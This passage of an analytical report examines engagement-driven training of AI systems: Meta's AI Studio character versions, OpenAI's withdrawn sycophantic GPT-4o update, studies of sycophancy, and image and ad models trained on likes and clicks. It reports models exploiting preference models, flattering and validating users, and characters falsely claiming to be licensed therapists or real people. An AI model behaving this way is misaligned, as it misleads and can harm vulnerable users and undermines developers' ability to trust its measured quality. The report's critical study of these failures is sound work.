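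The choice of prompts could also skew the training unintentionally. The researchers wanted to train the chatbot on conversations it handled badly, so they first selected prompts where its replies had low average scores. But long conversations received lower scores whatever the quality of the replies, so this rule selected four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. The researchers then switched to prompts where the chatbot's candidate replies varied most in score.

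### Breadth and depth

Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and depth measures how much the active users do. In words, the formulas are:

breadth = average, over everyone in the group, of (days with any engagement ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement in the group ÷ number of people who engaged at all

Nie and colleagues do not define engagement exactly, but their appendix suggests that depth is the number of messages sent. Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the current version's.

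Depth leaves out people who never engage, so it can rise simply because lighter users stop chatting. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 chat with a character, each on two days of the seven. Sixty of them send 40 messages each and forty send 15 each, for a total of 3,000 messages and a depth of 30. If a new version makes the forty lighter users stop chatting, depth rises by a third, to 40, even though total messages fall by a fifth, to 2,400. Breadth would reveal the loss, because it would fall by 40%, from 2.9% to 1.7%.

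### Results of eight launches

Meta opened the characters to the public on 29 July 2024, after developing seven versions internally. Annotators comparing version 7 with OpenAI's GPT-4o chose Meta's model 46.2% of the time, still slightly less often than GPT-4o. Eight more versions followed. The last two columns of the table show how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above its predecessor's, on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's staff and contractors, respectively.

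| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

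The researchers' main finding is that seven of eight versions improved engagement. This holds for breadth and depth separately, but only six versions improved both, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both by more than the margin of error.

These are large effects for changes to a product already in use, and random assignment makes it very likely that the new versions caused them. But each test lasted only a week. Some people may write more because a familiar character sounds different, and a week is too short to see that effect fade. Chai found that the reward model that lengthened conversations most was not the best for retention a month later, and Nie and colleagues report no comparable test.

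The preference model only loosely predicted the size of a gain. It favoured V10 more strongly than V13, but V13 raised depth five times as much.

### The failure of version 12

The preference model's scores on user prompts suggested that V12, released in November 2024, would be a clear improvement. The model picked V12's reply 70.7% of the time, more than for any other version. In the live test, however, breadth did not change measurably and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, a small drop that is only just distinguishable from chance.

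The researchers blame overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed V12 towards replies that were rare in the preference model's training data, so the model's scores for them were unreliable. The result reversed on prompts from staff and contractors, where V12 won only 43.7% of the time. V12 had learned to score well on one collection of conversations but had not become more engaging in general.

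Meta used two preference models. The first scored each reply alone and supplied the reward. The second compared two replies and picked the better one, and was meant to catch replies that had merely exploited the first model. But it preferred V12 in 66.8% of comparisons. Both models had learned from annotators' judgements, so they may well have made the same errors.

It is less clear what V12 did wrong in its conversations. Nie and colleagues mention "aggressive emoji usage" and describe a spike in emojis around V11 and V12. But according to their appendix, 16.7% of V12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% for V10 and 27.8% for the first version.

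After V12, the researchers decided that a new version's win rate on its training objective should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, because a higher rate suggests that the chatbot is exploiting the preference model. This limit serves much the same purpose as the penalty for drift in RLHF.

The evidence for a limit of 65% in particular is weak. The researchers write that V13 to V15 stayed within it, but V14 reached 68.1% on user prompts in their own figures, and it had the largest gain in breadth. V11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. V12 stands out much more clearly by the gap between its win rates on the two sets of prompts. Its win rate was 27 points higher on user prompts than on internal ones, while the two rates differed by at most 11 points for every other version. The researchers do treat such a gap as a second warning sign, but a single failure can't show how large a gap is dangerous.

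### Four faults in user signals

Meta's models of user behaviour predicted whether someone would continue the conversation, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. The researchers still decided against using the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

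One is that a thumbs-up often comes late, which teaches a model to favour long answers over clarifying questions.

Users also give a thumbs-up as they leave, when conversations often include thanks, compliments and good-night wishes. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter, much as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too early.

The balance of positive and negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 80% of reactions are positive in romantic role-play but only 40% are in image generation. A model could predict many reactions correctly just by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the reply. A chatbot trained against that model might raise its score by turning an ordinary chat romantic.

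The fourth problem is that the user's mood carries over from earlier in the conversation. Someone who has enjoyed a story for an hour will probably answer the next message even if it is dull. The models gave too much weight to this earlier satisfaction and too little to the reply they were supposed to score.

Meta kept its predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but only as extra scores when choosing replies for the chatbot to imitate in fine-tuning. User behaviour therefore still shapes the characters, but reinforcement learning has less room to exploit quirks in these signals. The researchers cite V12's failure as another reason for limiting the signals' role, which suggests that V12 may have used them as a direct reward, though the researchers never say so.

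### Emojis and unprompted pictures

Nie and colleagues tested whether the reward model was responsible for a chatbot's growing use of emojis. They deleted every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the score by themselves. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

They conclude that the habit came from the conversations used as prompts. A language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages, and training can strengthen that tendency. Their explanation is plausible, although the reward model may also have favoured a gushing style that usually comes with emojis. The researchers then cleaned up both the prompts and the rewards. A similar clean-up of stock phrases such as "OMG", which had appeared in about 4% of replies, cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live conversations.

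Images also raised engagement. V9 let users ask a character for an image, and breadth rose by 1.7% over a text-only version. V10 could also send images unprompted when it predicted that one would enrich the chat. Meta trained it to do this using only examples where several annotators agreed that the moment was right and that the image fitted the conversation. Breadth rose by another 2.1%, which the researchers attribute mainly to unprompted images. But that figure covers all of V10's changes, so the effect of the images alone is unknown.

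### Gains in quality and missing measures

Several results suggest that users got a better product as well as one they used more. V2 broke its character's instructions in 26.6% of test replies and V8 in 5.8%, as judged by a language model. In live conversations, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15. This improvement counts in the project's favour, because a user who is refused help with a ghost story is worse off.

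However, the researchers' summary is more favorable than their data. They say wrongful refusals to users fell to under 5%, but no version in their appendix has a rate that low. They also highlight a rise from 59.2% to 84.8% on a standard test of following instructions. That rise came before the public launch, and 84.8% is still below the 87.5% scored by Llama 3 70B, the model Meta fine-tuned to make V7. The drop from Llama was larger in mathematics, where Llama solved 68% of a set of hard problems and V7 solved 50.5%. V14 had recovered only to 58.7%.

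Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they did not measure whether users felt better or worse, came to depend on a character, or wanted to use it less. They tested factual knowledge with exam questions but did not check whether characters told users the truth. Like Chai, Meta could have added a short well-being questionnaire to its randomized tests.

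### Safety rules and reported behaviour

Meta's safety system uses automatic classifiers to check a character when someone creates or edits it, and rejects the character if it fails any required rule. People review uncertain cases and characters that users report. During a chat, the system blocks messages and replies that it classifies as unsafe. A new version of the model must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers give no figure for how often unsafe replies got through.

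Such a system can only enforce the rules it has, and Meta's were very permissive. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could say. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the document allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children and that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about those passages, Meta removed them, called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and admitted that its enforcement had been uneven.

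Internal documents in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. The filing also shows that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

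The document on chatbot behaviour did not require accuracy either. Its example of an acceptable reply recommends healing crystals for advanced colon cancer (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*). 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes weeks of conversations with therapist characters in AI Studio. When asked, most of the characters made up licence numbers and qualifications, and one claimed a doctorate and ten years' experience. Meta later gave its chatbots a script saying they were not licensed, and 404 Media found that characters with no connection to therapy recited it too.

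These therapist characters also show the limits of instruction-following as a measure of quality. Meta's judge counted a character's failure to keep up its assigned personality as a violation. A therapist character stays in role when it claims to have a licence, and it might well lose marks for admitting that it is software.

Horwitz reports that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had not fully recovered from a stroke, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta itself. It flirted with him, told him repeatedly that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet it, fell on the way to the train, and died of his injuries. The chat included a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Four months later, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other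 Meta characters still proposed romance and meetings, and still claimed to be real.

Horwitz does not identify the model behind Billie, so the case can't be traced to a particular version or to the training for engagement. Current and former employees told him that the permissive rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them recalled Zuckerberg complaining in 2024 that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on the death or on Zuckerberg's remarks.

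Meta has also tried letting characters message users first. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, Business Insider obtained guidelines for a project that trained AI Studio characters to follow up on earlier chats, partly to "improve re-engagement and user retention". If a user replies on a day they would otherwise have stayed away, that day counts towards breadth, even if the reply asks the character to stop messaging them.

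## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Meta set out to make its characters more engaging and measured each version against that goal, but OpenAI has never described its ChatGPT update of April 2025 that way. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had used users' reactions first as a reward during training and then as its reason for releasing the update.

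OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal and its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. That November, the New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity.

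### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

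Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### A new reward from thumbs

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

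OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that better use of memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It has not said what the primary reward was or how much weight each signal had, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed. In its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs data as something it already used to teach its models, but in its second it presented the reward based on that data as an addition. Perhaps the earlier use took a different form.

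OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself. But RLHF with a small β turns modest gaps in score into large differences in behaviour, so several changes that are nearly harmless alone can have a large effect together. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a candid reply and a flattering one, β is 0.1, and the candid reply scores 0.40 higher. Suppose also that each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15.

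| Changes adopted | Candid reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

With these invented numbers, a team that tested each change separately could miss the problem. Each of the three tests would have found 6 extra flattering replies per hundred, but the combined model would have produced 60 extra per hundred.

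### How version HH won

Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests with a small number of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI confirms that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. It says its A/B tests generally look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". But its account of this update does not mention users returning daily, so that detail depends on the employees' account.

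OpenAI trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups as one of the measures when testing it, so the test was not an independent check on that reward. Meta had a similar problem with version 12 of its characters, because both preference models had learned from the same kind of judgement.

OpenAI did have a more independent check. Its Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, talks to each new version in what staff call a "vibe check". A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

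OpenAI agrees that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. In its account, the company lacked the right test, whereas in the employees' account it launched despite a fairly specific warning. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review.

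OpenAI says it considered holding the update back over its testers' doubts but launched it because of positive signals from users. It now calls that decision "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

A/B testing also selects for traits that correlate with the test metric, whatever the training reward was. Suppose five candidates differ in how much they flatter, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with how often test users return. If the candidate with the highest return rate wins, it will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on returns, and therefore about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. If engineers build the next update from that winner, the effect can accumulate. OpenAI had released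 five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

It is less obvious why test users liked a model that the public ridiculed. OpenAI first attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use changes over time. A compliment that pleases someone at first may grate by the tenth message. But the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and a typical user may have preferred HH, as the A/B test indicated.

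### The March version and the reported harm

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described GG's replies as "more balanced". Yet Altman had written on X that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

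They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who talked to the chatbot about suicide in the weeks before his death in April 2025. ChatGPT suggested a crisis line from time to time but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

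HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that lasted for weeks or months. If ChatGPT's flattery contributed to those crises, the versions before and after HH matter more. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A collection of cases cannot show how often such crises occur, or how many of the people involved would have had one without a chatbot.

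OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied users' emotional well-being more systematically, with a survey of over 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. As with Character.AI's users, unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more. Still, the finding makes daily use a poor measure of well-being.

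### Do people prefer flattery?

The thumbs reward could have encouraged flattery only if people tend to reward it. Anthropic's researchers had examined this in 2023, using annotators and preference models instead of ChatGPT's users. Lee (2026) recounts in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, an article on the Korean blog Prism Agenda, that both were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's opinion. They also sometimes chose a persuasively written sycophantic reply over a correct one, and optimizing against the preference model sometimes made replies less accurate. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect the problem two years before HH.

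The most thorough later test is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, endorsed a user's actions. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the endorsing replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

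| Rating | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People liked the endorsing replies moderately more. The replies had a larger effect on how people saw their own conduct, about twice as large in the live chat. A thumbs-up would roughly correspond to the third row and a return visit to the fourth, but neither would show that the user had become less willing to apologize.

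The first experiment also varied tone. A warm, human-like style made no measurable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from what the reply endorsed. If the same is true of ChatGPT, reviewers who attend mainly to tone and style, as some of OpenAI's testers did, could overlook the endorsements that cause the harm.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. Their results may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. The return ratings also measure only whether participants intended to return, whereas the employees' account of HH concerns what users did.

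Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Each of the 438 participants discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot reported learning more, and they wrote longer replies that explored their thinking in more depth.

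The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one, so Lee concludes that today's chatbots already lean towards agreement. That fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, but the experiment's results would look similar if people were indifferent to extra validation and only disliked being challenged. The experiment also covered just one conversation on one kind of problem and did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may reasonably prefer the chatbot that teaches them less.

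Other experiments help explain why people like sycophantic chatbots. Given a choice of response styles, most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people discussed political issues. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme. The third experiment compared chatbots that offered facts with ones that only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts hardened people's attitudes most, but people enjoyed the conversation because of the validation.

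### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after the launch that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate to be 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures cannot show how much the new model helped without the same estimates for the months of HH and GG.

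OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Users protested that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage instead refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly by late 2025, the figure is 800,000.

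Their attachment suggests that GPT-4o did more than exploit its users. These people had tried the alternatives, knew the criticism, and explained at length what they valued, which is much closer to a considered preference than a thumbs-up. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that some might grieve for it as they would for a friend. The protests don't show which effect was more common, because people who were glad to stop using GPT-4o had no reason to join in.

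In response to the complaints, OpenAI took GPT-4o's warmth into account in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a "friendly" style. Letting people choose warmth is less risky than giving it to everybody, but a user who chooses a friendly tone isn't asking the chatbot to take their side in a quarrel.

### Sycophancy since HH

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. When it launched GPT-5, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies on prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%.

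More recent tests mostly examine whether chatbots hold to facts under pressure. Hedrih's *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (2026) describes a study in which researchers kept putting one false statement to seven language models as they chatted. The share of replies that endorsed the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, and some models wavered unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes an informal trial of GPT-6 in November 2026. The presenter asked ChatGPT for the capital of Australia and challenged its answer, Canberra, three times. He asked whether it was sure, then suggested Sydney, then said he was getting frustrated and told it to admit he was right.

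Such trials provide little evidence about the behaviour that made HH notorious. A chatbot could stick to its answer about Canberra and still assure a user that they were right to stop speaking to their sister. There is therefore much less evidence about how GPT-6 handles personal advice, where Cheng and colleagues found the effects on people's judgement.

Developers can reduce some of this behaviour with a simple instruction. Lee reports that De la Rosa and Madisetti, at Georgia Tech, ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut affirming replies by 73.8%, and having each model also check its own reply raised the reduction to 77%. The researchers did not test this with real patients. A company that adopted such a default would also have to accept that people may enjoy it less,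 as Hall and Hart's evidence suggests.

### Was it engagement optimization?

As far as public accounts show, the new training reward came from approval. Neither OpenAI nor the employees say that it included session length, further messages or return visits. HH's training therefore resembles that of Meta's assistant, which used hearts, more than that of Chai's chatbots.

If the four employees are right, the version OpenAI chose to release, HH, did better on both approval and retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them on the record that the company had begun tracking usage in early 2023, which was "controversial at the time". Nobody has reported whether OpenAI would have launched HH if users had liked its replies but come back no more often. Engagement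 probably contributed to the choice of HH, but the evidence does not show that the whole episode was engagement optimization.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that holding users' attention was not its goal. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign of ChatGPT's usefulness. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH supports its claim about attention, since that version had apparently raised daily use. But HH is also the best counterexample to Wong's argument, because users came back to it more often and OpenAI still concluded that it should not have released it.

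The pressure to raise usage continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had seen, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This was an engagement target for the company, and the report doesn't show that OpenAI turned it into a reward for the model, but the staff who chose the next version would have known about it.

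## Generated images, advertisements and video made for response

A chatbot's reply goes to the person who asked for it, but when a marketer asks a model for an advertising picture or slogan, thousands of people who didn't request it see the result. A reward model can therefore predict the marketer's taste accurately and still fail to predict what the audience will do.

### Image scores and likes

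Developers of image generators can choose from several reward models. PickScore was trained on choices from a website where people typed a description and picked one of the images a model made from it. The Human Preference Score, or HPS, was trained on similar choices from the chat service Discord. People who judge images this way know what they had in mind when they wrote the description, which someone scrolling past an advertisement doesn't know.

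Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, compared such scores with the likes that companies' images received on Twitter. The team, which included researchers at Adobe, collected 168 million tweets from 10,135 company accounts. They kept 365,129 tweets for the image analysis, posted by 592 accounts between January 2018 and January 2023. They left out news and sports accounts, whose likes depend mostly on events.

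The number of likes a tweet gets depends mainly on how many followers the account has. The researchers therefore compared each tweet with others from the same account and put its likes on a scale from 0 to 100. Three hundred likes might be near the top of the scale for a small hotel chain and near the bottom for Gucci. They called an account's top 10% of tweets "high" and its bottom 60% "low". Tweets in the high group averaged 2,435 likes, and those in the low group averaged 132.

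This corrects for account size but not for how many people saw each tweet, so the adjusted figure, like a Reddit score, reflects both how much people liked the tweet and how widely it spread.

| Predictor | Correlation with adjusted likes |
|---|---|
| ImageReward, trained on annotators' comparisons | 0.03 |
| CLIP score, for how well an image fits its description | 0.04 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.07 |
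| PickScore | 0.07 |
| HPS | 0.07 |
| GPT-4V, a general model, after three examples | 0.15 |
| EngageNet, trained on likes, without company or date | 0.45 |
| EngageNet with company and date | 0.62 |

The first five scores are close to useless for this purpose. If scores and likes both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that the higher-scoring of two random images also got more likes about 52% of the time. With a correlation of 0.62, that would happen about 71% of the time.

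The test is somewhat unfair to PickScore, however. PickScore was trained to compare two images made from the same description, but here it has to compare a handbag with a laptop. Likes also vary for reasons that can't be judged from the image, such as a sale or a celebrity's visit. A marketing department had presumably accepted every image in the data before it was published, so the obvious failures were already gone and approval of the image could explain less of the difference in likes.

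### A score retrained on likes

EngageNet, the model in the last two rows, began as LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. The researchers trained it to predict adjusted likes from an image, its description and colours, the company's name and the posting date. They also paired about 120,000 well-liked tweets with unrelated images and gave these pairs low scores, so that the model couldn't rely on the text alone.

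The company's name improves the prediction even though the likes are already relative to the account, possibly because the researchers dropped tweets in the low group with 20 likes or fewer. A small account would lose most of its unpopular tweets, so its name would predict a high score. The date may help because accounts gain followers over time. Neither the name nor the date has anything to do with the picture, so 0.45 is the fairer figure to compare with PickScore's 0.07, and it is still about six times as high.

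A second test gives better evidence that EngageNet learned something about images. Khurana and colleagues divided the number of people who marked a Flickr photo as a favourite by the number who viewed it, which largely removes the effect of exposure. After further training on 15,000 Flickr photos, EngageNet's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with this rate. LLaVA, given the same Flickr training but not the Twitter data, reached 0.23.

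A model can predict people's approval well but be almost useless to a marketer for predicting an audience's response until someone retrains it on that response. The retraining is easy. EngageNet started from a model anyone could download and used public labels.

### What changed in the pictures

The researchers then tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, produce pictures that EngageNet would score highly. They trained one version on well-liked images and another by reinforcement learning, with EngageNet's prediction as the reward. The table gives average scores for images made from the descriptions of well-liked tweets.

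| Version of the generator | Predicted likes (0–100) | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.1 | 5.20 | 17.35 |
| Trained on well-liked images | 62.0 | 4.81 | 17.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 5.18 | 17.41 |

Training the generator to imitate popular images raised predicted likes by about 10%, while the aesthetic score fell and PickScore barely changed. The researchers found that its images had begun to use techniques from advertising photography, such as appeals to social identity, in which a picture suggests what sort of person uses the product. A developer who watched only PickScore would have concluded that the training had done nothing.

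They also used GPT-4V to compare similar images that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other but that got very different numbers of likes. Images from the jeweller Bulgari tended to get more likes when they had prominent branding and bright backgrounds, and Airbnb's when they had natural light and greenery.

A third method left the generator unchanged and replaced the request with the most similar description from a set of well-liked images. This raised predicted likes by about 10.5% on average across the generators tested. In one of the paper's examples, a living room with a couch and a rug did poorly, while a similar room with large windows did well. Such a substitution is fine for a mood picture, but a landlord who used the method to advertise a flat with small windows would get an attractive picture that didn't match the flat.

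All these gains are predictions, because no audience saw the new images. The version of EngageNet that scored them had also trained on the test images, which is why its correlation with likes reached 0.87. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the reward model and the scoring model were closely related, much like the two preference models that both favoured version 12 of Meta's characters.

In the one check Khurana and colleagues ran with people, participants' choices between pairs of generated images matched EngageNet's ranking 64% of the time. However, participants had to pick the image they found "more visually appealing and engaging", which is closer to an annotator's judgement than to what people do in a feed. The images also came from three generators of quite different ability, so people may simply have preferred the better-made ones.

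Approval and engagement overlap more than the correlations suggest. Developers tuned a variant of Stable Diffusion XL, one of the generators in the study, on people's choices between images. On descriptions from poorly liked tweets, the variant's predicted likes were 4.6% higher than the ordinary version's. Reinforcement learning with EngageNet raised the older generator's score on the same descriptions by only 3.7%. The comparison is rough because the generators differ, but training for approval seems to fix some faults that audiences also dislike.

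The researchers propose an "Engagement Arena" where others can compete on this measure. It is modelled on Chatbot Arena, but EngageNet replaces the voters. The best generator they tried, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, beat companies' real images 46% of the time.

### Meta's click-trained advertising model

Meta has applied the same idea with real customers. Since November 2023 it has offered advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations on their text, such as a line inviting people to visit a bookshop. The advertiser can run up to five versions, including the original, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing one more often.

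The first models behind Facebook's tool for writing ad text imitated edited examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, whose reward came from real people's clicks. Other researchers have instead used simulated buyers to train models that write sales pitches.

The data came from the many advertisers who had already written several texts for one advertisement and let Meta test them with the same picture, title and targeting. If 3.3% of views of one text led to a click, against 3.1% for another, the first counted as preferred, just as if an annotator had picked it. Meta's researchers collected about 7 million such pairs, using only texts with at least 2,000 views each, and trained a reward model on them with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They had also tried a model that predicted click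 rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks only about 57% of the time. Noise in the labels must be part of the reason. With 2,000 views each, the two texts above would get about 62 and 66 clicks on average, and chance would put the worse one ahead about a third of the time. Many texts had far more views, but wording probably has only a small effect on clicks. The delivery system may also have shown the two texts to somewhat different people.

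A weak predictor can still be a useful reward, because a slight advantage adds up over hundreds of thousands of advertisements. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to maximize

average score − β × KL divergence − α × length

The last term was necessary because the model tended to write long texts without it. Even with the term, after a certain amount of training the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore stopped training earlier. They chose the stopping point using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgements, so people's stated preferences helped limit how long the model was trained for clicks.

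### Ten weeks on Facebook

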